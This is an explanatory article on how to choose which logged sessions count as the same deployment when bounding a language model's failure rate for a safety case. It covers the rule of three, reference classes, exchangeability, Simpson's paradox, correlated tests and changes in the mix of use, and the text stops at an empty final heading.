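# Choosing what counts as the same deployment when estimating failure rates in safety cases

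## What a failure rate refers to

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades, and AI developers have more recently begun to consider them for large language models. Some safety cases are quantitative, meaning that they include a claim that the system fails less often than a stated rate. To support that claim, someone runs the system many times, records the failures, and calculates how high the true rate could be. Most of this is ordinary statistics, but deciding which of the recorded runs were runs of the system now being judged is difficult, and it has to be done before the calculation.

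Suppose a developer wants to release a language model with tools, so that it can run code or send email on a user's behalf. The developer holds records of 60,000 sessions and found no failure in any of them. Those sessions come from every version of the model so far. The current version produced 6,000 of them, and in 300 of those 6,000 it had tools. The highest failure rate that fits the evidence, at 95 per cent confidence, depends on which sessions the developer counts:

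| Sessions counted | Number, all failure-free | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures per million uses, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| Current version | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| Current version with tools | 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

The last column of the table multiplies the rate by a million uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does to turn test results into expected incidents. The table contains no mistakes, yet the same logs support a forecast of at most 50 failures or at most 10,000.

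The rows do not contradict each other. Suppose the current version fails in 1 of every 100 tool sessions and nothing else ever fails. Tool sessions on the current version make up 300 of the 60,000 sessions, or 0.5 per cent, so the failure rate over the whole collection is 0.005 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000. A developer could report the top row in good faith and still ship a system that fails as often as the bottom row allows. The other 59,700 sessions help to estimate the current version's failure rate with tools only if the model's behaviour without tools, or in older versions, has some bearing on its behaviour with tools now. That depends on the system, and a formula for confidence bounds cannot show whether it is true.

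### What the number describes

A demand is an occasion on which the system must act and can fail. For the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, a demand occurs when something goes wrong in the plant and the reactor needs to stop. For a chatbot it might be a conversation, and for a coding agent a task. The failure probability is the chance that a randomly drawn demand from a stated deployment ends in the failure under study. Reliability engineers call this the probability of failure on demand. A deployment is a model version together with its instructions, tools, serving software, users, setting and period of use. Its operational profile is the share of demands of each kind, such as requests for recipes, requests for legal advice or requests in Portuguese.

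A software failure probability measures uncertainty about when a program will meet circumstances that make it fail. Some software experts used to call such probabilities meaningless, because software fails systematically and the same input produces the same fault every time. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the reply that most engineers now accept: a program that failed in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur exactly, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will arise in use.

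A failure probability therefore depends on both the program and how it is used. Suppose a program fails on every request of one awkward kind, and only on those. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. If a different group of users sends that kind as 1 in 1,000 of their requests, the same program has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Language models usually generate words partly at random, which adds another source of chance, but their failure probability still depends on use.

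This is why a safety case has to state where it applies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists scope as one of four components of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. In the paper's sketch of a case for a large AI model, the scope covers the architecture, the training process, the safeguards and who has access. It also includes an expiry condition. The developer leaves a margin for likely capability gains from better prompting and further training, and has to write a new case once those gains use up the margin.

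### The bound from a failure-free record

Write q for the unknown failure probability, and suppose the tester runs N independent demands. Each passes with probability 1 − q, so all N pass with probability (1 − q)^N. If q were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The tester picks a level of luck too small to rely on, α, often 0.05, and finds the q at which a clean record has exactly that chance:

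(1 − q)^N = α, and therefore q = 1 − α^(1/N)

If q were any larger, the probability of seeing no failures would be below α. The tester therefore rules out larger values and reports this q as an upper bound at confidence 1 − α.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − q) = ln α. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so q ≈ −ln α / N. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so the bound is close to 3/N. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The values in the table above are 3/60,000, 3/6,000 and 3/300. Even with 300 sessions, the approximation gives 0.01, close to the 0.0099 from the exact formula.

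At 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because −ln 0.01 is 4.605. A claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands therefore needs about 4,600 demands without a failure. Bishop and colleagues give the figure as 4,602, while the exact solution of the equation above is 4,603. Their figure fits a Bayesian calculation that initially treats all values of q as equally likely, which has the same effect as one extra clean test. The difference of one test hardly matters, but the two calculations support different claims. The equation allows a tester to say that a system failing once in 1,000 demands would pass this test only 1 per cent of the time. An assessor who wants to say that there is a 1 per cent chance that the system is worse than 1 in 1,000 also needs a prior, which is a view of how probable the various failure rates were before testing.

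A stricter claim needs proportionally more demands without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 failure-free demands, and showing one below 1 in a million takes 3 million. Some flight-critical avionics must fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one test rig. A single failure raises the bound by more than half, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. If one of the 300 tool sessions had failed, the bounds in the table would have been about 1 in 13,000, 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 63.

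Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, licensed in the early 1990s, shows how such a figure is used in a real decision. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software in the reactor's main protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the safety case for the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure on qualitative grounds, such as the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Testers ran the software on a large, statistically representative set of operating cases only later, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. Few developers of language models can test as those testers did, on one fixed piece of software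 with one job.

### What the bound requires

For their 4,602 demands, Bishop and colleagues assume that the tester detects every failure and raises no false alarms, and that each test case is as likely to come up in testing as in operation. The derivation also needs the tests to be independent. All three conditions are harder to meet with a language model than with a reactor protection system.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem of matching testing to use for AI agents. They assume a fixed target deployment distribution, draw each test input independently from it, run the system, and mark the output 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if not. They then extend the method to tasks drawn from another distribution, provided that the tester knows how the two differ. Without that knowledge,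 a bound on the failure rate from easy tests applies only to easy tests.

The independence assumption fails when testers run similar inputs many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* reports 9,000 generations per model, from 90 prompts run 100 times each. That is a sensible way to compare models. But suppose a model had passed all 9,000 runs. Putting N = 9,000 into the formula would give a bound of 1 in 3,000. If whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the prompt, the tester effectively has only 90 observations, and the bound is 1 in 30.

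If the tester detects a share s of the failures, a demand produces a recorded failure with probability sq, and the bound on q becomes 3/(sN). Detecting only half of the failures therefore raises the bound from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. The value of s is uncertain, since testers can measure it only on failures that they already know about. Many teams now have a second language model grade the outputs. Li and colleagues show how to use such a judge as a cheap substitute for some of the ground-truth labels without losing the statistical guarantee. The tested model's own confidence is a poor substitute for those labels. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares six ways of deploying models on clinical questions. In all six, the median confidence on high-risk and unsafe outputs was only a few percentage points below the median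 on correct ones.

The tester must also have defined what counts as a failure. The clinical study's main finding, given in its title, means that a long record of accurate answers cannot substitute for a record of safe ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* scores the same generations under several definitions of failure, and the ratio of one model's failure rate to another's changes with the definition.

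The formula also assumes that the tester fixed the length of the test in advance, a condition that is easy to break without noticing. Developers often find a failure, patch the system, start counting again, and report the final clean run. If the patches achieve nothing, a system whose true failure rate equals the bound has a 5 per cent chance of passing each attempt and a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Li and colleagues designed their method for developers who check results as they go and decide whether to continue, so their bound holds whenever the developer stops. It applies to the probability that the next session contains a new kind of failure, which equals the failure probability until the first failure is seen.

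### The parts of a deployment that can change

Even a tester who satisfies all of this has a bound only for the deployment tested. Many changes can turn one language model deployment into another. The developer can retrain the weights, reword the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), add or remove tools, or adjust safeguards such as filters that block certain requests. Engineers can change the software and hardware that run the model. New users may want different things, write in another language or hold much longer conversations. The date also matters by itself, because websites change, new attacks circulate, and the model's knowledge of the world becomes outdated.

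Changing the serving software can raise the failure rate, even though it looks like the most innocent item on that list. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested this in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. They studied conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate answers and uses a calibration sample to decide how inclusive the set must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90 per cent. They kept the weights and the questions the same and varied two settings: quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its top choices. Eight small models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, under one fixed deployment setting. When calibration used that same setting, the sets contained the right answer 90.2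 per cent of the time. When calibration used one of the eleven other settings, the average fell to 63.9 per cent and the worst case to 50.8, so the average share of misses rose from about 10 per cent to 36. These are misses on exam questions, by models far smaller than the leading ones. On other models and datasets, the same kind of mismatch did little damage or even made the sets more cautious than they needed to be, but a tester can't know beforehand which of these will happen.

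The same problem occurs in commercial products. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Three changes were responsible, none of them to a model's weights. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4 and restored it on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a caching optimization with a bug, which it fixed on April 10. On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt to make the model less wordy, then withdrew it on April 20 because, in combination with other prompt changes, it had hurt coding quality. A log from those seven weeks that recorded only the model's name would mix five configurations. The faults affected quality, not safety, but a safety record kept this way would have mixed the same configurations.

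According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's own testing missed the problems because staff were using different builds from the public, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality from a prompt change. The previous year, according to InfoQ (2025), three separate bugs in request routing and compilation had intermittently degraded Claude's answers while Anthropic was serving it on three hardware platforms. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, recommends that auditors test the configuration people can actually deploy, not only the one the vendor benchmarked.

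There are never enough sessions that match the planned deployment in every respect to estimate a failure rate from those alone. The list above has nine parts: weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards, serving software, users, language, length of conversation and date. If each could take only three values, there would be 19,683 combinations, and 60,000 sessions spread evenly over them would leave about three in each. That is too few to support a useful bound on the failure rate, even if none of them failed.

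### The reference class problem

Philosophers have long called this difficulty the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases whose failure frequency someone uses to judge the current case. Every case belongs to many such classes, and their failure frequencies differ.

In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn considered how to insure the life of an Englishman with consumption living in Madeira. The English in Madeira die at one rate and consumptives there at another, so an insurer could calculate two different premiums for the same man. Venn saw no contradiction, because he held that a probability describes a series of cases and never an individual. He advised insurers to prefer a narrower series, since its members resemble the man more closely, but not one so narrow that it lacks enough statistics. In the opening example, the 300 tool sessions are relevant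 but few, while most of the 60,000 may be irrelevant.

Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works tolerably when the classes nest, as in the opening table, though someone still has to decide how many sessions make the statistics reliable. It gives no answer when the classes overlap without nesting. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, quote a puzzle of this type about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 per cent if we count him as a member of the crowd, 10 per cent if we count him as a scout and 33 per cent if we count him as a Canadian. He is the only Canadian scout in the data, so there are no reliable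 statistics for that narrower class.

Developers often face Alfred's problem. Suppose that 5,000 of the 60,000 sessions involved tools, nearly all of them on older versions. To judge the current version with tools, the developer could rely on sessions with the same weights but no tools, or on sessions with the same tools but different weights. Neither class contains the other. Reichenbach held that such cases have no formal solution and that the only remedy is more data on the overlap, which here means more than 300 sessions of the current version with tools.

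Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, divides the problem into a metaphysical part and an epistemological part. The metaphysical part is the question of what the probability of an event really is, given that different classes yield different answers. Hájek dissolves it by treating every probability as conditional. Failure has one probability given this deployment and another given that one, and there is no further fact about its probability apart from any deployment. A safety case can adopt this view by stating the deployment next to the rate. Hájek concedes that the epistemological part remains, since one still has to decide which records to rely on in forming a belief about the stated deployment.

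Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful, at least about people who make predictions in bulk, such as a hospital with a statistical model that gives each patient a probability of readmission. They show that, even if each prediction is somewhat arbitrary, two models that fit the evidence equally well cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of the patients. If the models differ by more than some tolerance ε on at least a share ε of patients, the hospital can split those patients into those to whom the first model gives the higher probability and those to whom the second does. At least one of these groups contains a share ε/2 or more of all patients, which is enough to measure its actual readmission rate. The models' average predictions for that group differ by more than ε, so at least one model misses the actual rate by more than ε/2. The hospital corrects that model, which lowers its squared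 error, and repeats the process. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process ends with two models that agree to within ε on all but a share ε of patients.

The cases on which two models disagree thus become their own reference class, and the data can show which model is wrong about them. The method also needs relatively little data. Roth and Tolbert estimate that, with reasonable starting models, it takes no more than 34,000 samples to reach agreement to within 0.05 on 95 per cent of cases, with 95 per cent confidence. For frequent errors, such as a coding agent's failed tasks, a developer could use the method much as the hospital would.

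When failures are rare, the procedure may never start. A model that puts the failure probability at 1 in 1,000 and one that puts it at 1 in 100,000 differ by less than 0.001, so they already agree at a tolerance of 0.05. Tightening the tolerance ε to 0.001 would require roughly 3 billion sessions, because the sample size grows as 1/ε^3.5. That figure already allows for the very small squared error that any sensible model has when failures are rare. The guarantee also exempts a share ε of cases. Tool sessions on the current version made up 0.5 per cent of the developer's records, so at a tolerance of 0.05 two models could disagree widely about every one of them and still count as reconciled.

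The procedure settles disputes by drawing fresh cases from one fixed distribution, which a hospital can supply because it gets new patients every day. A developer deciding whether to release a new version has only one system to judge and, before release, hardly any cases from its real use. The new deployment is like Alfred in this respect, and Roth and Tolbert say their method does not remove the problem for individuals. A developer who wants a better figure than 1 in 100 therefore has to run more tool sessions or defend using sessions from other versions and settings. That defence depends on a judgement that statisticians call exchangeability.

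## When records can be counted together

Cases are exchangeable for an assessor if knowing their order and labels would not help the assessor predict which of them will fail. Suppose exactly one of three sessions failed. An assessor who judges the sessions exchangeable thinks the failure is equally likely to have come first, second or third. In general, the assessor gives a pattern of passes and failures the same probability however the sessions are reshuffled. If the assessor then learns that only the third session had tools, and thinks tools make failure more likely, the sessions are no longer exchangeable for that assessor.

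In that example, the assessor's knowledge changed while the sessions stayed the same. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with an urn that holds balls of two colours in an unknown proportion. The proportion is fixed and no random process chose it, but someone who judges the draws exchangeable reasons as if chance had first picked the proportion and then the balls. Exchangeability describes how that person uses information, so two assessors who know different things about the same logs can reasonably disagree about it. This does not entitle an assessor who knows which sessions had tools to ignore that information to get a larger sample.

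Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If an assessor thought that sessions were independent and already knew their failure rate, 60,000 clean sessions would not change the forecast for the next one. Exchangeable sessions do carry information about each other, because they share a rate that nobody knows. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that makes this exact. If a sequence of cases is exchangeable however long it goes on, the share of failures settles down to some limit q, and the assessor's probability for any particular pattern of k failures in n cases is

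∫ q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) dπ(q)

where π is the assessor's prior, a distribution over the possible values of q. In plain words, the theorem permits an assessor who judges the cases exchangeable to treat them as independent trials with one unknown failure rate. The order of the log no longer matters, only the two counts. For example, if the prior makes all values of q equally likely, then after n clean sessions the probability that the next one fails is 1/(n + 2). That is 1 in 60,002 with all of the developer's sessions and 1 in 302 with only the 300 tool sessions on the current version.

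The theorem does not establish whether the cases are exchangeable. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti did not think rationality required anyone to assume that they are.

### Records that come in groups

A developer's logs usually come in groups that someone has a reason to distinguish, such as versions or settings. Partial exchangeability is the judgement that the order of sessions within each group carries no information, although which group a session belongs to might. An assessor who makes this judgement can reshuffle sessions within the old version or within the new one, but can't swap sessions between them. Under the version of de Finetti's theorem for partial exchangeability, each group has its own unknown rate, and the prior is a joint distribution over all the rates.

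That joint prior determines how much one group's record affects the estimate of another's failure rate. If the assessor is certain that two versions fail equally often, their records can be added together, which is called complete pooling. If the assessor thinks the rates are unrelated, even a million clean sessions on the old version provide no evidence about the new one's rate. Most real opinions fall between these two, and hierarchical models represent them through partial pooling. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) recounts that de Finetti called this kind of reasoning analogy.

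Statisticians used to regard pooling as a bigger step than many do now. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a blog post, quotes an objection that the statistician Oscar Kempthorne made in 1972 to treating schools as exchangeable. He pointed out that school records show wide differences and asked whether the assumption was realistic in practice. Differences alone don't rule out the assumption, because someone who doesn't know which schools do better can still treat their names as uninformative. The objection does hold once the records show which schools do better, because the names are then informative and a model has to use them. Likewise, a developer who already suspects that tool sessions are riskier than chats needs a model that distinguishes the two.

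### Which group the next case belongs to

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, argue that inference is a passage from a set of recorded cases to a new one. An analyst therefore has to say which recorded cases the new one is exchangeable with, and the records can't settle that by themselves. Their main example has 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment:

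| Recovered | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The treated patients recovered more often overall, but treated men recovered less often than untreated men, and treated women less often than untreated women. The overall rate was higher with treatment because most of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often whether or not they were treated. A new patient should therefore refuse the treatment, even if nobody knows the patient's sex. If that patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the chance of recovery is 40 per cent with treatment and 50 per cent without.

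Lindley and Novick then keep the same numbers but change what they describe. The treatment becomes a white variety of plant and the control a black one, recovery becomes a high yield, and the two sexes become tall and short plants. A farmer should now follow the bottom row and plant the white variety. Height is a result of the variety and the farmer can't choose it separately, so future white plants will be tall about as often as the white plants in the record were.

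The two tables are identical, so no calculation on them can show which reading is correct. Lindley and Novick suggest using the order of events as a guide. Sex comes before treatment and may have influenced who received it, so the comparison has to hold sex fixed. Height comes after the choice of variety and is one of its effects.

This applies fairly directly to language models. The user's language and the kind of task are set before the model acts, so a comparison of two versions should hold them fixed. The number of tool calls is determined afterwards and depends partly on the version. Suppose failures mostly happen in long sessions and a new version is safer because it finishes sooner. Comparing old and new sessions of equal length would hide the improvement. Some features are awkward because they depend on both the situation and the model. For example, a conversation may be long because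 the user had a hard problem or because the model rambled.

Splitting the records further does not guarantee a correct conclusion either. Lindley and Novick note that dividing the patients again, say into rural and urban, could reverse the result a second time. They also admit that observational records can't rule out such a factor, and that some judgement of exchangeability is therefore needed.

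### A combined rate that points the wrong way

Reversals like the one among the patients are called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson. They are easy to produce in deployment logs. Suppose that a developer compares two models, each with 100,000 recorded uses:

| Failures | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 9 in 90,000 | 12 in 99,000 |
| Tool-using tasks | 20 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
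| All uses | 29 in 100,000 | 15 in 100,000 |
| Expected per 100,000 with equal shares of each | 105 | 156 |

The new model has the higher failure rate in both settings. It fails about 12 times per 100,000 in chats, compared with 10 for the old model, and 300 times per 100,000 in tool-using tasks, compared with 200. But its combined rate is about half the old model's, because both models fail much more often in tool-using tasks than in chats, and these tasks make up 10 per cent of the old model's record but only 1 per cent of the new one's. That difference in mix could easily arise if the developer released the new model to chat users first.

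In the last row, both models do the same mix of work, half chats and half tool-using tasks. The old model has (10 + 200)/2 = 105 failures per 100,000, and the new one has (12.1 + 300)/2, or about 156. The new model also does worse on the old mix, with about 41 failures per 100,000 against 29.

These records are not strong evidence that the new model is worse, because its rate in tool-using tasks is based on 3 failures. Analysts usually check a gap by calculating a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. By convention, they call the gap statistically significant if the p-value is below 5 per cent. The gaps in chats and in tool-using tasks are both far from significant, but the gap in the combined rates is just significant, with an exact p-value of 4.9 per cent. A developer who tested only the combined rates would find a significant result in favour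 of the new model, even though the result was due entirely to who used it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of recorded cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, although within every age group it was higher in China. The entry also explains that this kind of reversal can't happen if both groups have the same mix of subgroups, such as ages or settings. Randomly assigning users to the old and new models would make the mixes nearly equal in a large sample.

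Full reversals may be uncommon. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which they occurred at most 3 per cent of the time, though it says such figures may not apply well to real data, which people can divide in many ways. A combined rate can also mislead badly without a reversal. If the new model were 5 per cent safer than the old one in each setting, the combined rate would fall by 61 per cent because of the shift to chats.

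### Why a test for equal rates gives little protection

When failures are common, it is reasonable to test whether two groups of records have different failure rates and combine them only if the test finds no significant difference. But the test will usually find no significant difference when failures are rare, even if the rates differ enough that the groups should be kept separate.

Suppose one group fails once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 1,000. In 3,000 tests of each, the expected numbers of failures are 0.3 and 3, and a typical result is 0 and 3. If the rates were equal, each of the three failures would be equally likely to come from either group, and all three would come from the same group a quarter of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.25, and an analyst would conclude that the groups show no significant difference, even though their rates differ by a factor of ten.

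If the first group had no failures, the second would need at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Overall, the significance test would detect this tenfold difference only about 6 per cent of the time. The analyst would need around 11,000 tests of each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With that many tests of the group that matters, the analyst would have much less need to use records from the other group.

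Standard software may not catch the problem. RADS, a reliability data tool from Idaho National Laboratory, uses a chi-squared test to decide whether groups can be pooled. The test compares the failures in each group with the number expected if all the groups had the same rate. RADS gives a mild warning when an expected count is below 1 and a stronger one when it is below 0.5. In the example, the expected count is 1.5 in each group, so the analyst would see no warning. The chi-squared statistic would be 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance. According to the laboratory's documentation, the test also ignores the order of the groups, and a test for trends may be better for comparing periods of time. The chi-squared test could miss a slow rise in failures across ten successive versions, for example.

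Estimating how different the rates could be is more informative. With 0 failures in the first group and 3 in the second, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the second group's rate to the first's runs from about two-fifths to infinity. With an interval this wide, the result is not evidence that the rates are equal.

Oil & Gas Journal's *PIPELINE FAILURE RATES-1* (2006) describes how pipeline analysts kept adding kilometre-years of records because this reduced the statistical uncertainty. According to the article, this is valid only if the physical, environmental and maintenance differences between the pipelines are negligible. For rare failures, analysts therefore have to justify combining records mostly from knowledge of the systems, such as what changed between two versions and why the change should not affect the failure in question.

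### Tests that resemble each other

Even within one version and one setting, repeated runs of one prompt provide less evidence about the failure rate than the same number of runs of different prompts. This is also true of a hundred paraphrases of one prompt by a red-teamer (someone who tries to make a model misbehave) and of fifty turns from a single user.

The usual correction is the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would estimate the failure rate equally precisely. Suppose that N tests come in clusters of m, such as m paraphrases of each prompt, and that two tests from the same cluster have correlation ρ. The outcome of one test has variance q(1 − q), where q is the failure rate. A cluster also contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different tests, and each pair adds a covariance of ρq(1 − q). The number of failures in a cluster therefore has variance

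mq(1 − q) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent tests would have only the first part, mq(1 − q). The clustering multiplies the variance by the bracket, so the effective sample size is

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

When failures are rare, the correlation ρ is roughly the chance that a failure will recur on a rerun or a paraphrase. If s is the probability that a second test in a cluster fails given that the first did, then ρ = (s − q)/(1 − q), which is almost equal to s when q is small.

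In the earlier example of 90 prompts with 100 clean runs each, the bounds of 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30 are the two extremes:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tests | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 4,523 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 826 | 1 in 275 |
| 0.5 | 178 | 1 in 59 |
| 1 | 90 | 1 in 30 |

The bounds are approximate because the formula is for the variance of an average, not the probability of a clean record, but they are close enough for planning. If a flawed prompt fails on one run in ten, an exact calculation gives 1 in 305 instead of the table's 1 in 275. More runs of the same prompts would barely help, because at a correlation of 0.1 the effective number cannot exceed 900, while 9,000 unrelated prompts would give the full 9,000.

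A tester can't estimate the correlation ρ from a record with no failures, because ρ describes how failures cluster. The tester has to take the value from earlier versions or from milder failures, and justify that choice.

Clusters of users can do as much damage as clusters of prompts. Suppose that the developer's 300 clean tool sessions came from 12 employees, with 25 sessions each, and that ρ is 0.2. The effective number is about 52, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 17. If one enthusiast had contributed 190 of the sessions and the other 11 employees 10 each, the effective number would fall below 12. (With unequal clusters, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by N.)

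Comparisons between versions of a model also need replication at the level at which the version varies. *The Many Halls Problem* (Senn, 2021) illustrates this with student diets. If one hall of residence gets one diet and a second hall gets the other, the study has only one hall per diet, however many students live in them, and any difference could come from the halls. Likewise, if a developer gives the old model to one corporate customer and the new model to another, any difference in failure rates could come from the customers, even if the developer collects millions of sessions.

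### Allowing for doubt about independence

Choosing one value of ρ treats the dependence between tests as known. In practice an assessor may think that the tests are probably independent without being sure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to carry that doubt through to the conclusion. They use a simple model in which x is the failure probability and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability that n demands in a row all pass is

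(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

When λ equals x, one outcome does not affect the next, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. When λ is 1, the dependence is total and the probability is 1 − x, no matter how large n is. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then pass a million tests in a row with probability 0.9999. This could happen if the test generator never produces the kind of input that causes trouble, or if the grader cannot detect the failure.

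Salako and Zhao combine this model with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that fits them and gives the least confidence in the system. In the first paper's example, the target is a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the figure that applied to the hardwired backup protection system at Sizewell B. Three imaginary assessors start 60, 63 and 83 per cent confident that the system meets this target. Each assigns 5 per cent probability to positive dependence between tests (failures cluster, and so do passes) and 5 per cent to negative dependence.

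Doubt about whether the tests are independent makes almost no difference at first. As tests without failures accumulate, an assessor who assumes independence keeps growing more confident, while the conservative assessor's confidence peaks and then falls towards zero.

Comparing two explanations for a very long clean record accounts for this counterintuitive fall. One is that the system is excellent but imperfect, with a failure probability of, say, 1 in 100,000. Such a system has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, but only about a 0.005 per cent chance of passing a million. The other is that the system misses its target and the tests are so strongly dependent that they can't expose the shortfall. Under that explanation, the probability of a clean record stays at 0.9999 however many tests are run, so it eventually becomes the more probable of the two, even if it was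 very improbable at the start. Doubts about negative dependence hardly matter, because a long run of passes is evidence against it.

The result changes if the system might contain no faults at all, since a perfect system passes every test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider a reactor protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70 per cent sure that it is fault-free. More failure-free tests never reduce confidence, but they can't raise it to certainty. If the assessor gives positive dependence a probability of φ, confidence in the target levels off at very nearly 0.7/(0.7 + φ). This limit is about 93 per cent when φ is 5 per cent, and still below 99 per cent when φ is 1 per cent.

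The second paper also calculates bounds after 100,000 tests without a failure. Assuming independence, the 99 per cent bound is about 1 in 27,000 for a system that might be fault-free and about 1 in 21,000 for one that can't be. For the system that can't be fault-free, assigning a probability of just 0.35 per cent to positive dependence raises the bound to 1 in 10. The paper describes this increase as four orders of magnitude, but its figures give a factor of about 2,100.

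Language models look more like the system that can't be fault-free. Salako and Zhao put the software of self-driving cars in that class because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and language models do too. The 1 in 10 figure comes from the worst prior that the stated beliefs allow, in which the tests are either independent or dependent in the most harmful way possible, so it is not an estimate of how often such a system fails. It shows that the original bound depended much more on assuming independence than on the 100,000 tests.

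The model of dependence is also crude. It links each demand only to the one before and keeps the strength of that link constant throughout the test. In a language model's logs, dependence is more likely to come from sessions that share a prompt, user or grader than from the order of the sessions, and it may change when the developer updates the software.

An assessor can still address the worst case. A few failures can help, because an isolated failure among many passes shows that the dependence is not total. Further passes can then raise confidence towards certainty, though this may take a great many. Without any failures, Salako and Zhao say, the assessor needs other evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations for a clean record. Planting known failures among the outputs would show whether the grader catches them, and comparing the test inputs with a fresh sample from real use would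 show whether the generator leaves out hard inputs.

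## When the mix of users and prompts changes

Sometimes only the operational profile differs between the old records and the new deployment, because new people start using a chatbot or existing users ask for different things. This is the easiest kind of change to correct for, provided the developer can sort demands into classes and knows how common each class will be.

Suppose the classes are languages, so that every conversation belongs to exactly one. Write pᵢ for the share of use that falls in class i, and qᵢ for the failure probability within that class. The overall failure probability is

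Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

A developer who knows each class's failure rate can find the overall rate for a new mix by putting the new shares into this sum. The earlier comparison of two models at equal shares of chats and tool-using tasks used the same method. The overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest class rates, so a new mix can change it only if the classes fail at different rates.

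Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, show how much this can vary between models. They tested several models, now outdated, on two sets of reading questions called BoolQ and RACE-H. GPT-4o answered about 91 per cent of BoolQ correctly but only 55 per cent of RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 per cent. Putting those scores into the sum gives these failure rates:

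| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.4% | 15.4% |

The two models fail at similar rates for users who mostly ask BoolQ questions, but GPT-4o fails almost three times as often as the other model for users who mostly ask RACE-H questions. The middle row weights the two datasets by their relative sizes. Anyone who reports a plain average over all the questions is using that mix as an operational profile, probably without meaning to.

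### A bound when no test has failed

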